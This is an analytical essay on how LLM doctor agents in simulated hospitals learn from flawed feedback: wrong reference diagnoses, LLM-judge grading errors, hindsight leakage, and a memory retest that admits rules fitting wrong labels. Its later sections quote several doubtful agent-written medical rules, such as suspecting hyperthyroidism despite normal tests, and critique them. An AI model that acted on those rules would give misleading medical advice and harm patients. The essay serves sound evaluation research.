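In both versions' descriptions of the training method, the answer key alone, not the patient's recovery, determines whether a decision goes into the case base or leads to reflection. The main text of version 3 refers to patients the agent has "successfully treated", but according to its appendix, a case enters the case base if the answer is correct. Neither version reports how many patients recovered, or any experiment in which recovery determined what the agent stored.

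Learning from the answer key at least protects the doctor agent's case base from faults in the simulated recovery, since a wrong diagnosis is not added when a misdiagnosed patient gets better. But it also means that the agent has not learned from the effects of its treatments.

### Why outcomes are harder to supply

A diagnosis describes the patient before the doctor acts, so a designer can assign it in advance and a hospital can record it. An outcome depends on what the doctor does next. Let Y(a) be a patient's health a month after treatment a, and Y(b) their health a month after receiving treatment b instead. The benefit of choosing a over b is Y(a) − Y(b). A real patient receives only one of the two treatments at that moment, so the record can contain only Y(a) or Y(b).

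A designer who wanted to assign outcomes in advance would need one for each combination of 339 diseases, three levels of severity and three treatment plans. That makes 3,051 outcomes, before allowing for age, pregnancy or other illnesses. Clinical trials could supply average effects for only some of these combinations.

Learning the effects from patient records has a different problem, which is that doctors don't assign treatments at random. In an invented example, a drug lowers the death rate from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 5% to 4% in mild ones. There are 1,000 patients of each kind, and doctors give the drug to 900 of the severe cases and 100 of the mild ones. Of the 1,000 patients who receive it, 274 die, compared with 85 of the 1,000 who don't. A model trained on these records without data on severity would estimate that the drug more than triples the risk of death, although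 it lowers the risk in both groups.

Recording the severity would solve the problem here, but the problem remains when doctors act on something they don't write down, such as how ill a patient looks.

### Judging the plan against guidelines

Many recent simulators score the treatment plan but not its effects. In OpenHospital, a language model compares treatments with medical guidelines and scores their safety, effectiveness and fit to the patient. The effectiveness score is therefore the model's opinion of a written plan. The average score rose only from 58.49% to 61.52%, a smaller gain than for tests or diagnoses. MedEvoEval also scores the plan, using a list of expected points, and the case ends when the doctor agent submits the plan.

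*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used such scores to change a model's weights. Its doctor agent practised on about 57,000 generated cases, and an automatic rater scored its diagnoses, treatment plans and communication. On new cases, the agent's average score for managing the patient's care rose from 3.98 to 4.52 out of 5. Clinicians compared the agent with the untrained model on 97 cases, without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained agent's plans in 75.3% of them. This is good evidence that training improved the plans in doctors' judgment, but the doctors were also rating plans rather than whether patients recovered.

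Guidelines carry information about outcomes because they draw on trials with real patients, so a plan that follows a good guideline is likely to help. But an agent trained this way can't discover a treatment better than the recommended one, because the rater can't detect that it works better.

The Clinical Environment Simulator models a shift in an emergency department, during which patients can get worse if the doctor agent neglects them. *Asclepius* (2026), a study that tests doctor agents in the simulator, describes patients with hidden thresholds for deterioration, changing vital signs and complications that develop during the shift. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) reports that the simulator also models limits on beds, staff and equipment. A language model still gives the final grade, scoring the diagnosis, the critical actions, their timing and the decision about where the patient goes next.

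### Learning outcomes from patient records

Another approach is to train a model on real records to predict how a patient's condition will change, which researchers call a medical world model. In *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) found only 14 studies that met their strict definition. Most of the work they reviewed was retrospective, limited to one task or not yet clinical. They also warn against confusing forecasts of what will happen with comparisons of what would happen under different treatments.

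*EHRWorld* (Mu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on about 110,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, the database of real hospital records. The model receives the patient's details, the diagnoses and all earlier events, and predicts the result of each new test. When a doctor gives a drug, the model adds it to the history, where it can influence later predictions. The researchers then had the model predict 579 stays it had not seen, from admission to discharge, building on its own earlier predictions. They compared it with several general models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced.

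| Accuracy over a whole hospital stay | EHRWorld-14B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical results within 10% of the real value | 47.5% | 43.5% |
| Numerical results within 25% of the real value | 71.6% | 67.4% |
| Normal or abnormal status (F1 score, where 1 is perfect) | 0.667 | 0.627 |
| Results in words, such as bacteria found (F1 score) | 0.913 | 0.553 |

Training on records clearly helps with test results written in words, and somewhat with numeric ones. When the model had the real history before each prediction, 80.6% of its numbers were within 25% of the true values, so errors build up over a stay when it relies on its own earlier predictions. A margin of 25% is also far too wide for some tests. A normal blood sodium is about 140 millimoles per litre, and levels 25% lower or higher, 105 or 175, are life-threatening.

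A more basic problem for judging treatments is that the model receives diagnoses from the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of the stay. These diagnoses can include complications that developed in hospital. If the summary lists kidney failure, the model may predict failing kidneys even when the doctor agent has chosen a treatment that would have prevented it. Mu and colleagues leave testing comparisons between treatments to future work, and they note that their data may reflect doctors' existing habits.

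Training on records seems to make simulated test results more realistic. Zhu and colleagues found that simulators trained on records kept 70–84% of the diagnostic signal in real laboratory results, while models given only a prompt kept 16–62%.

*APRIL* (2025) uses language models to predict patients' potassium and sodium levels after a specific treatment. A comparison with MIMIC-IV showed clinically useful accuracy, which was higher for potassium than for sodium. This comparison is possible only for the treatment each patient received, so it can't show whether the model would be right about a different treatment.

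That matters most when an agent learns from the predictions, as in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026). In this paper, a language model practises treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a world model predicts the patient's short-term response to each treatment. Unlike the doctor agent in Agent Hospital, this agent gets feedback on the effects of its choices. But if the world model is too optimistic about a rarely used treatment, the agent may learn to choose it more often, and there are few real cases to correct the prediction.

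### Calculating outcomes from physiology

A physiology engine calculates the effects of treatment from equations for the heart, lungs and other organs. The best-known open example is Pulse. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) describes how to use it to simulate sepsis. Researchers enter a patient's age, sex, weight, vital signs and illness, then advance the simulation an hour at a time, giving fluids or drugs that raise blood pressure. They can rerun the same patient with a different treatment, so the engine supplies the outcomes of both treatments, Y(a) and Y(b), though their accuracy depends on the equations.

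Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes*, ran Pulse 1,280 times with different vital signs and ventilator settings, for healthy lungs and three degrees of lung failure. Of these runs, 51.8% passed all the checks. Most of the others failed only because the values had not settled by the end of the run, but 126 gave physiologically implausible results and 20 broke down numerically. Pulse's maintainers say they have never done a formal sensitivity analysis, which would show how strongly the results depend on the inputs.

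Passing these checks doesn't make a prediction correct either. Real records show only one treatment per patient, but they can sometimes prove a prediction wrong. Suppose 60% of similar patients received treatment a and 80% of those recovered, which is 48% of all the patients. The other 40% received something else, and anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered under treatment a. The true recovery rate under treatment a must therefore be between 48% and 88%. An engine that predicts 95% is wrong, but one that predicts 70% may or may not be right.

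Nanini and colleagues cite a study by Cornish and colleagues that used records in this way and found errors in Pulse's response to sepsis treatment, mainly in electrolytes, metabolism, acid–base balance and the skin. Doctors rely on several of these measurements to judge whether a patient with sepsis is responding to treatment, so a doctor agent trained on Pulse could learn the wrong lesson from the errors.

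## How often the feedback is wrong, and who has checked

A competent doctor would disagree with the software's verdict on the severe "cold" with a positive COVID-19 test. Feedback fidelity is the share of verdicts that competent clinicians would agree with.

Researchers could measure how often the feedback is wrong by checking a sample of decisions from a training run. They would show clinicians everything the doctor agent saw, along with its answer, but hide the reference diagnosis. The clinicians would judge whether each answer was right, and the researchers would count how often the software's verdict differed from theirs. If 400 decisions produced an error rate of 10%, the true rate would probably lie between 7% and 13%.

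### Faulty cases and faulty grading

A verdict can mislead because the case is faulty or because the grading is. Let u be the share of cases in which the evidence does not support the reference diagnosis. Let g be the share of answers that the grader compares wrongly with the reference diagnosis, either by rejecting an answer that means the same thing or by accepting one that doesn't. If each mistake reverses the verdict and the two occur independently, the verdict misleads whenever exactly one of them occurs:

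error rate = u(1 − g) + g(1 − u)

If each mistake had an invented rate of 5%, the feedback would be wrong in 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of cases. The total is slightly below 10% because the two mistakes sometimes occur together and cancel out. For example, the doctor agent might diagnose COVID-19 in the patient with the "cold", and the grader might wrongly accept the two as the same disease.

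The formula somewhat overstates the effect of faulty cases, because the software's feedback on them is sometimes right. If the doctor agent diagnoses this patient with asthma, the software marks the answer wrong, and so would a doctor. If this were true of a fifth of the answers to faulty cases, the error rate in the example would fall from 9.5% to 8.6%.

The two mistakes may not be independent either, since a confusing file may lead to a vague answer, which is harder to grade. If each mistake occurs 5% of the time, the feedback's error rate could be anywhere from 0%, if they always coincide, to 10%, if they never do.

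A constant error rate also affects the two memory stores differently as the agent improves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 9.5% of verdicts are misleading and the doctor agent is right about 500 of 1,000 patients. The software marks about 500 answers wrong, including about 48 that are right. Once the agent is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, the software marks about 86 right answers and 90 wrong ones as wrong, so nearly half of the answers that lead to reflection need no correction. Meanwhile, new entries in the case base become more reliable, because the share of wrong answers among them falls from almost 10% to about 1%.

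### How well graders match diagnoses

Version 1 of Agent Hospital accepts only an exact disease name from its list. Software can compare two names almost without error, so g is close to zero. Many later simulators let the agent answer in its own words, as a doctor would. A language model, called an LLM judge, then usually compares the answer with the reference diagnosis and decides, for example, whether "heart attack" means the same as "myocardial infarction". AgentClinic calls its judge a moderator, and MedEvoEval calls its judge a manager.

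The judge needs rules about how precise an answer must be. Chen and colleagues instructed theirs, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to treat "pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia" as a match but to reject "infection" for a urinary tract infection. Two senior physicians then applied the same rules to 200 answers from 16 models. Their average agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.92 for diagnoses and 0.89 for treatment plans. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

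κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the judge and a physician each accept 60% of the answers, they would agree by chance on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of them. A kappa of 0.92 then means they agree on about 96%.

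A judge might also favour answers from its own model. GPT-5.4 was one of the models under test, so Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 regrade three leading models. No diagnostic score changed by more than 0.6 percentage points, and the ranking stayed the same. This is good evidence for the ranking but weaker for individual verdicts, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

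*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) relies less on a language model's judgement. Its software translates the submitted diagnosis and the correct one into codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, and accepts the answer if both codes fall in the same category. If they don't, the software looks up both names in a database of medical terms, and a language model decides only the remaining borderline cases. The results matched human labels for 96 of 100 pairs of diagnoses.

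The designer partly decides what counts as a match. ICD-10 puts ordinary influenza A and influenza B in the same category, so this software would accept one for the other, while Agent Hospital would mark the answer wrong. The looser rule suits a doctor choosing a treatment, because the same drugs treat both, but a laboratory tracking which virus is spreading needs the stricter one.

Zhang's check is the most relevant to learning agents, because 36 of its 80 outputs came from runs where the doctor agent used a memory. Two physicians graded the outputs without seeing each other's grades or the manager's. When Zhang sorted the diagnoses into two groups, at least mostly correct and the rest, the manager agreed with one physician on 86.25% of outputs and with the other on 90%. The physicians agreed with each other on 91.25%.

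These three percentages give an estimate of g. The manager disagreed with one physician on 11 outputs and with the other on 8, for a total of 19 disagreements. The physicians disagreed with each other on 7 outputs, and because there are only two possible grades, the manager had to disagree with exactly one of them on each. The other 12 disagreements must come from 6 outputs, each counted twice because the manager contradicted both physicians. The manager was therefore wrong on 6 of the 73 outputs on which the physicians agreed, or 8.2%. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 17%.

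One of Zhang's scoring rules may contribute to these errors. The manager first compares the diagnosis with the reference diagnosis and its accepted alternative names. It then lowers the diagnosis grade if the treatment plan departs seriously from the expected one, even if the doctor agent named the right disease. This second step changed whether the diagnosis counted as strictly correct in 127 of 2,520 outputs (5%).

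Zhang also tested whether the verdict depends on the model that plays the manager. The original manager, Kimi-K2.5, regraded 520 outputs and largely repeated its verdicts on strict correctness (kappa 0.97). Two other models graded all 2,520 outputs and agreed with it less closely (kappas of about 0.87). Models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so the physicians' check is stronger evidence of accuracy.

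Tang and colleagues use five language models to score the quality of a whole consultation in ClinDEF. For each part of the score, the software drops the highest and lowest of the five marks and averages the other three. The models' scores correlated strongly with those of three human experts, at 0.80 to 0.87. But g can't be calculated from a correlation, because a judge that gave every consultation ten points too many would still correlate perfectly with the experts.

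In the checks by Chen and colleagues and by Zhang, the physicians judged whether each answer matched the reference diagnosis, not whether it was right for the patient. High agreement therefore means that g is low, whatever the value of u.

### Checks on the simulated patients

To estimate u, someone has to read the cases. Several research groups have had people check their simulated patients. One of these groups, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, built patient agents to test a program that helps choose antidepressants (*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, 2026).

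| Researchers | Reviewers | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Three physicians and two doctoral researchers | 200 cases | 93.5% coherent and realistic; 99.0% did not reveal the diagnosis |
| Zhang | Two physicians | 50 exam questions converted into cases | Diagnosis preserved in all 50 |
| Chen and colleagues | Two physicians | 32 consultations | 96.9% of the patient's replies consistent with the record |
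| Mansouri and colleagues | A physician and a nurse | 300 conversations | 93.3% free of invented symptoms and contradictions of the file |
| Shawon and colleagues | Human annotators and a language model | 500 conversations | 96.6% of 8,210 medical concepts accurate |

Of these audits, ClinDEF's comes closest to measuring u. All five reviewers read the same 200 cases and judged whether the patient's answers and the test reports fitted the disease's characteristic features. By majority vote, 13 cases failed.

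The resulting 6.5% is only a rough guide to u, because an unrealistic case may still support its reference diagnosis and a realistic one may support another diagnosis equally well. A reviewer who is told the diagnosis is influenza B and asks whether the symptoms fit will approve a file that fits influenza A just as well. Reviewers are more likely to notice this problem if they see only the file and have to name the disease themselves.

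A patient profile in Tang and colleagues' paper shows how knowing the assigned disease could affect a reviewer's judgement. A 35-year-old woman lost a great deal of blood after giving birth, could not breastfeed and stopped menstruating. This history suggests Sheehan's syndrome, in which severe blood loss damages the pituitary gland. But the syndrome usually lowers prolactin, the hormone that drives milk production, and hers is raised, although partly in a form that has little effect. She has also had a pituitary adenoma, a benign tumour that can raise prolactin. The profile doesn't name the assigned disease. If it is Sheehan's syndrome, a reviewer who knew this could reasonably find that the history fits, while one who didn't might look for another explanation for the raised prolactin.

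In Zhang's audit, the physicians compared each simulated case with the exam question it came from. One suspected that two cases contained clinically important invented information. The other thought that five cases failed to separate the patient's history properly from the examination results. The diagnosis had a perfect result on all 50 cases, but with a sample that size the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. The comparison also can't reveal mistakes in the exam's answer key, because a faithful conversion preserves them.

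In Chen and colleagues' study, two physicians assessed the reference diagnoses when they selected cases for GPAgentBench-2K. This should make u low, but the physicians could see the recorded diagnosis while they decided. They also checked the LLM judge and the patient agents, so an error they both tended to make could pass all three checks.

In Chen and colleagues' audit, 3.1% of the patient agent's replies contained something that the patient's record did not support. If such errors are independent, a consultation with five replies has about a 15% chance of containing at least one. Many of these errors would not affect the diagnosis, but an invented fever or a wrong date for the first symptom could.

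Mansouri and colleagues found fewer problems per conversation, although they gave their patient agents poor memories, anxiety and limited medical vocabulary. Their system checks each reply against the patient's file before the doctor agent sees it. Without that check, the patient agent invented symptoms in 24.2% of its replies.

Shawon and colleagues' 96.6% is a share of individual medical facts, such as a past illness or a drug, so it can't be compared with a share of whole conversations. Agreement among human annotators had a kappa of 0.73, which leaves some doubt about what counts as accurate.

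A patient agent can follow a faulty file exactly. Suppose the patient with the severe "cold" tells the doctor agent about every symptom in his file, including the loss of smell, and invents nothing. His replies would pass a check against the file, but the reference diagnosis would still be wrong. These audits can rule out misleading verdicts caused by a patient agent departing from a good file, but they can't be used to estimate u unless someone has also checked the files.

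If a simulator had the 6.5% from ClinDEF as its u and the 8.2% from MedEvoEval as its g, about 14% of its verdicts would be misleading. No simulator is known to have both rates, so this is only an illustration. It suggests that an error rate above 10% is quite possible even in carefully built simulators.

None of these groups showed clinicians the evidence a learning doctor agent had seen, without the reference diagnosis, and then compared their judgement with the verdict the agent received. Zhang's check of 36 outputs from runs with memory comes closest, but the physicians graded those outputs against the supplied reference.

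### What the doctor agent could have known

Even when a file supports its reference diagnosis, the doctor agent may not have seen the supporting evidence. In VeriSim, a patient may deny drinking alcohol and admit it only after sympathetic questions, or may forget when the pain began. These obstacles lowered the diagnostic accuracy of seven models by 15 to 25 percentage points. In such cases, it is fair to mark a diagnosis wrong only if a competent doctor would have got the missing information.

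Most of the failure verdicts in VeriSim were probably fair, because a careful doctor could have avoided many of the mistakes behind them. Mansouri and colleagues attribute 43.6% of the diagnostic failures to doctor agents that followed a patient's digressions, such as a story about a family trip, towards the wrong disease. Another 38.2% occurred because the agents didn't ask patients to explain everyday expressions such as "sugar problems". In the other 18.2%, the agent settled on a diagnosis too early.

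Shawon and colleagues found a similar problem in the antidepressant program. Its first choice of medical concept was right 81.9% of the time for patients with a good command of medical language, but 47.6% of the time for those with limited health literacy. A verdict against the program can be fair even when its error came from a misunderstood word rather than a gap in medical knowledge.

Cases built from real records can have the opposite fault of giving the doctor agent information that a doctor would not have had at the time. Zhu and colleagues prepared the records of 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV. For 1,053 of these patients, they compared different descriptions of each patient. One contained what staff had recorded on arrival, such as the main complaint, blood pressure and temperature, along with past illnesses, allergies and family history. Another was a summary that a language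 model had written from the discharge notes, as the makers of some benchmarks do. A further description was the history in the discharge summary itself, which a doctor writes once the diagnosis is known.

Four fairly small language models read these descriptions and chose among 50 groups of diagnoses. On average, they were right for 25.4% of patients when given the information available on arrival, 39.7% when given the benchmark-style summaries and 45.3% when given the discharge histories.

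Benchmark makers usually try to prevent such leaks by removing the name of the disease. Zhu and colleagues deleted diagnostic terms from all the descriptions, and the models did slightly worse on each of them, but the gaps stayed as large as before. Some of the clues were in other terms, such as "melena" (black stools caused by bleeding in the gut), which points to the diagnosis without naming it. The gaps also appeared in a second group of 1,091 patients, for whom the researchers had set success criteria in advance. In that group, the summaries raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and the discharge histories by 18.1.

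Doctor agents that could order tests also did better with the later descriptions, but by a smaller margin. Six such agents, each allowed up to eight examinations with real results, gained 7.2 points from the summaries and 12.5 from the discharge histories. Their ranking hardly changed, so a benchmark built from these texts can show which agent is better while exaggerating how good they all are.

The gaps are an upper bound on the effect of hindsight because the description from arrival lacks information that a real doctor would have. An emergency doctor asks how the illness began and developed, but MIMIC-IV contains no notes of that conversation from the time. If a discharge history mentions black stools, the patient may have reported them on arrival, or the doctor may have learned about the bleeding only from a later examination. Any improvement in the models' performance from that fact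 is due to hindsight only in the second case. The records don't show which case applies, so hindsight may account for all or only part of the gap of about 14 points between arrival records and summaries.

Suppose a patient arrives feeling weak and dizzy, and a scan the next day shows bleeding in the gut. A doctor agent that sees only the arrival record suspects dehydration and orders blood tests. The software compares "dehydration" with the final diagnosis and marks it wrong, though a competent doctor might have started the same way. If the agent reads the discharge history instead, it learns that the patient had black stools and diagnoses the bleeding. The software marks this answer right, but the agent may have had an easier decision than a doctor seeing the patient on arrival.

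A designer who uses real records therefore has to choose between these faults. Showing only early evidence makes the decision realistic, but reasonable answers are marked wrong more often. Adding later evidence makes the verdicts fairer but fills the case base with examples that depend on information that may not be available when a patient arrives. Part of the solution is to have clinicians judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, instead of using the final diagnosis as the only standard.

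The gap measures how many more answers match the recorded diagnosis when the description changes. It isn't an error rate for verdicts, which would require knowing how many of the mismatched answers clinicians would have accepted on the earlier evidence.

Zhu and colleagues also found that telling a model the diagnosis before it invented laboratory results made those results at most 1.4 percentage points more revealing. But in an exploratory test on 175 patients, one doctor agent included the correct diagnosis in its top five more often when given results invented by a model that knew the diagnosis than when given real results.

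Agent Hospital's generator also has something like hindsight, but the gaps were measured on descriptions of real patients, so they can't be applied to files a model wrote from scratch.

### What Agent Hospital checked

In version 1, Li and colleagues write that constructing the cases "involves manual verification of information" to make sure they follow medical logic. In describing this step, they don't say who did the checking, how many of the roughly 10,500 records they read or how many they corrected. At two minutes per record, reading all of them would take 350 hours, so they may have read only a sample. The severe cold with a positive COVID-19 test shows that at least one serious error got through.

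Version 3 gives the job to its quality-control agent. VeriSim offers some evidence of how well language models do this kind of work. When Mansouri and colleagues only told a model to check the patient's replies, the share of replies with invented symptoms fell from 24.2% to 17.8%. It fell to 6.7% when the checker could also consult a database of medical concepts and the patient's complete record. In a separate test on 200 claims labelled by experts, this checker caught 90% of the invented ones.

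Checking against a reliable text clearly helps, and the knowledge base in version 3 can serve as that text. A quality-control agent that compared the severe "cold" with the entry on the common cold should catch the positive COVID-19 test. But VeriSim's checker has an easier task because it has the facts about each patient, whereas Agent Hospital's has only a general description of the disease and could approve a file that fits another disease equally well.

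The benefit of such a checker depends on how many faulty files it misses. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 files are faulty, and the checker removes 90 of those and no others. That leaves 10 faulty files among 910, so u falls from 10% to about 1%. If the checker catches only half of the faulty files, u falls to about 5%. The number of files it rejects is not enough to distinguish these outcomes, so someone has to read a sample of the files it accepted.

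The test scores in version 3 limit how often the software could have marked a right answer wrong. On average, the trained doctor agents gave the accepted diagnosis for 95.31% of test patients. The software marked the other 4.69% of answers wrong, so at most 4.69% of all its verdicts could have been right answers marked wrong. At the start of training, that limit was 23.02%.

The scores put no comparable limit on how many wrong answers the software marked right. The haematology agent gave the accepted diagnosis for all 200 of its test patients. If the evidence in any of those files pointed to a different disease, the agent's answer was wrong and the software still counted it as correct.

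## What the memory check proves about a stored lesson

When the software marks a correct diagnosis wrong, the doctor agent writes a rule against a mistake it didn't make. The rule must pass an admission check to enter the experience base, but the software runs that check with the same reference answer that produced the misleading verdict, so passing doesn't show that the rule is sound.

### From a verdict to a stored rule

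In version 1, an answer that matches the reference answer goes into the case base without any further test. After a mismatch, MedAgent-Zero, Agent Hospital's learning method, takes three steps:

1. The agent receives the question, its own answer and the reference answer, and writes a rule.
2. The software adds this rule to the original question, and the agent answers again.
3. If the new answer matches the reference answer, the software stores the rule in the experience base. Otherwise it discards the rule.

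Some failures therefore add no rule to memory. Li and colleagues' plots show that the number of stored rules stays below the number of wrong answers throughout training on all three tasks.

Version 3 credits the idea to an earlier paper from Tsinghua. Yang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Failures Pave the Way*, had a language model answer a stream of questions and write "if …, then …" rules after its mistakes. If x is the question, y the reference answer and f(x, r) the model's answer when it has rule r, their software keeps the rule only when

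f(x, r) = y

The main text of version 3 describes the same retest on the same patient. Its appendix adds a second test, in which the agent applies each rule to questions drawn from medical documents, and the software discards the rule if it leads to a wrong diagnosis. Because differences in format had distorted retrieval, a language model then rewrites the rules in a common format, following examples that people selected. The rewritten rules go through the test too. Version 3 also keeps version 1's relevance filter, which drops unhelpful rules at retrieval.

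### When the reference answer is wrong

The retest measures whether a rule gets the agent to give the reference answer. The model that wrote the rule had already seen that answer, so it could write whatever rule would produce it. Neither of these is much of a problem when the reference answer is correct.

If the reference diagnosis is wrong and the patient's file supports a different one, a rule that leads the agent to the supported diagnosis fails the retest, because the answer still doesn't match the reference. The check therefore rejects that rule and admits one that leads the agent to the wrong diagnosis.

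The severe "cold" with a positive COVID-19 test shows how this could happen. If the doctor agent diagnosed COVID-19, the software would mark the diagnosis wrong and ask for a rule. The agent might write that a positive test for the virus does not exclude a common cold when the nose and throat are inflamed. If the agent then changed its answer to a cold because of this rule, the software would store the rule. If the agent instead wrote that a positive nucleic acid test outweighs a negative antigen test, it would diagnose COVID-19 again, and the software would discard a sound rule. The record and the procedure are real, but both rules are invented for illustration.

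The retest proves little about a rule's reasoning, even when the label is right, because a rule can pass by naming the answer. The rule for the patient with a two-week cough, for example, names chronic bronchitis, so an agent that reads it and gives that diagnosis may have learned only the answer. *MediSkill-Evo* (2026) describes a later clinical agent that addresses this problem by screening new lessons for leaked labels before they enter memory. It also screens them for safety and supporting evidence.

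A rule can also pass by luck. If an agent gives the correct diagnosis half the time and a wrong one otherwise, it will pass the retest half the time even when the rule has no effect. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. A better control would be to repeat the question without the rule, or with an irrelevant one, and see how often the answer still changes.

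Seeing the right answer doesn't ensure a good explanation either. In an experiment outside medicine, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) showed models the correct labels for questions they had got wrong and had them rewrite their explanations. When the researchers used randomly chosen explanations as examples in later prompts, the rewritten ones lowered the average score by 0.035 on one dataset and raised it by 0.067 on another. *Honest Lying* (2026) found that agents with less information, which learned only whether they had passed or failed, systematically misidentified the causes of their failures on tasks with many steps.

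### An experiment with altered labels

Yang and colleagues tested what their method learns when the labels depart from ordinary judgement. They took two collections of tweets, one labelled for offensiveness and one for irony. They then labelled every tweet containing a hashtag as offensive in the first collection and as ironic in the second, which changed 476 labels in the first and 255 in the second.

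The model learned rules that fitted the altered labels. One stored rule was that a controversial hashtag makes a text likely to be offensive. On the relabelled tweets, adding the rules raised the model's accuracy against the altered labels from 16.8% to 26.5% for offensiveness and from 42.8% to 48.7% for irony.

The paper presents the method's ability to adapt to any label as a strength. It is one for some purposes, such as getting a model to apply a company's own definition of offensive language, because the labels express what the company wants. But a diagnosis is supposed to be a fact about the patient, so a label can be wrong, and the method will adapt to wrong labels too.

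The model's answers still differed from most of the altered labels in the offensiveness test. This was partly because the model failed to find the right rule, since accuracy on the altered tweets exceeded 80% when the researchers supplied the hashtag rule. A clearly stated rule can evidently change many of the labels the model would otherwise give.

The altered labels also followed a simple pattern, which makes them easier to learn than scattered errors. If Agent Hospital's generator regularly labeled severe colds as COVID-19, many of the resulting rules would contain the same error, whereas occasional random mislabeling would produce rules with different errors.

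### Testing a rule on other questions

Version 3's second test partly addresses this objection because the expected answers no longer come from the patient who prompted the rule. A rule that a positive COVID-19 test is compatible with a common cold might pass the retest, but it would probably fail a question based on a medical manual's description of COVID-19. The second test can also catch a rule that fits one unusual patient but misleads the agent about others.

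The documents connect this test to real medicine. In version 1, the doctor agent read these documents, which included about 4 million tokens (words or parts of words) from the Merck Manuals, a standard medical reference, and more than 5 million from a medical news site. But a language model writes the questions and can make mistakes.

A multiple-choice case printed in Version 3 shows the problem. A 65-year-old man has an unsteady gait and frequent falls, and the task is to choose the most likely cause. The options include Binswanger's disease and subcortical arteriosclerotic encephalopathy, which are two names for the same disease, but the answer key accepts only the second. The explanation begins by describing enlarged fluid spaces in the brain without raised pressure, which fits a third option, normal pressure hydrocephalus. If the software used this question to test a rule, an agent that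 chose "Binswanger's disease" would fail, and the software would discard the rule.

The value of the test also depends on which questions the agent has to answer. Li and colleagues don't say how many each rule faces or how the software selects them. If it picked 100 at random from questions spread evenly over the hospital's 339 diseases, the chance that any of them concerned a given disease would be only about 26%. A bad rule about shingles would therefore usually pass because none of the questions would be about shingles. Choosing questions similar to the one that prompted the rule would make the test much stricter.

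If the questions come from the case base, the agent has already answered them correctly, so a useless rule will usually pass as long as it does no harm. The test would then show that a rule is safe on those questions, but not that it helps.

The relevance filter comes too late to fill this gap, because the language model is then selecting rules that seem helpful for the current patient, without any new evidence on whether they are true. The filter might exclude a false rule that conflicts with the model's prior knowledge, but a false rule about COVID-19 tests is highly relevant to the next patient who has one.

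### The rules in print

Li and colleagues print five rules in version 3, and three of them raise doubts. The first of these three, retrieved for Kenneth Morgan, is to distinguish shingles from chickenpox by looking for VZV, but that virus causes both. Doctors usually tell them apart by the rash, which covers much of the body in chickenpox and forms a band on one side in shingles.

The rule could still pass the retest because it also includes the earlier patient's correct diagnosis, shingles rather than chickenpox, and the agent would need only that to correct its answer. But if a later patient has chickenpox and blisters that contain the virus, the same rule could lead the agent to diagnose shingles.

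This rule comes from a figure that illustrates the method, so it may not be a real entry. The dermatology agent trained on at most 20,000 patients and got 23% of test patients wrong before training, which suggests it had no more than about 4,600 diagnostic errors to learn from, but the rule numbers in the figure run up to 9,581. Either the numbering covers several departments or tasks, or someone made up the numbers for the figure.

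The second doubtful rule, from the exam question about the woman with an overactive thyroid (hyperthyroidism), is that the disease can cause symptoms "even when thyroid function tests are normal". The stated reason is that the disease can be subclinical or early. In subclinical hyperthyroidism, the thyroid hormones are normal, but thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which the pituitary gland produces, is low. Since TSH is the main thyroid function test, a full set of normal results is strong evidence against the disease. The rule is defensible only if "thyroid function tests" means the thyroid hormones alone.

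The rule seems to have been written to explain away a patient whose results didn't fit the assigned diagnosis. It mentions heat intolerance, palpitations and weight loss "in this case", then explains why normal tests need not matter. Possibly the simulation assigned hyperthyroidism, the generator wrote normal test results, and the doctor agent sensibly diagnosed something else. The model then had to explain why the answer was hyperthyroidism after all. This is an inference from the wording, and the model may simply have added a clumsy general warning. Li and colleagues could check, because the software saves the original question with each rule.

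The rule did no harm in the exam question, which gives no thyroid results. It could harm a patient who has palpitations and weight loss from another cause, and whose normal thyroid tests are evidence against hyperthyroidism. If the agent followed the rule and prescribed methimazole, the drug could, in rare cases, dangerously lower the patient's white blood cell count.

The third doubtful rule has a similar form. It recommends considering vascular dementia, which results from damage to the brain's blood supply, in patients with mental decline, impaired movement and an unsteady gait, "especially when initial neurological exams are normal". But impaired movement and an unsteady gait are themselves abnormal neurological findings. Vascular dementia often causes such findings, so a normal exam is a poor reason to suspect it more strongly. The agent retrieved this rule for a man with a weak left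 leg and an abnormal reflex, so the final clause didn't apply to him.

Two of the five rules therefore favour a diagnosis despite normal results. Li and colleagues present both as helpful to the agent, and both passed the relevance filter. One would expect such rules if some files did not support their labels, but five rules are far too few to show how common the problem is.

### Label errors among the failures

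As an agent improves, misleading verdicts make up a growing share of its marked failures, which matters even if wrong labels are rare. In an invented hospital with two possible diagnoses, suppose 2% of the labels are wrong and the agent's mistakes are independent of the labelling errors. If the agent misdiagnoses a mislabelled patient, its answer matches the wrong label, so the wrong answer goes into the case base.

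| Per 1,000 patients (invented figures) | Agent errs on 30% | Agent errs on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers marked wrong | 294 | 49 |
| Right answers marked wrong | 14 | 19 |
| Share of marked failures that are label errors | 4.5% | 28% |
| Wrong answers stored in the case base | 6 | 1 |

With u as the share of wrong labels and e as the agent's true error rate, the share of marked failures that are label errors is

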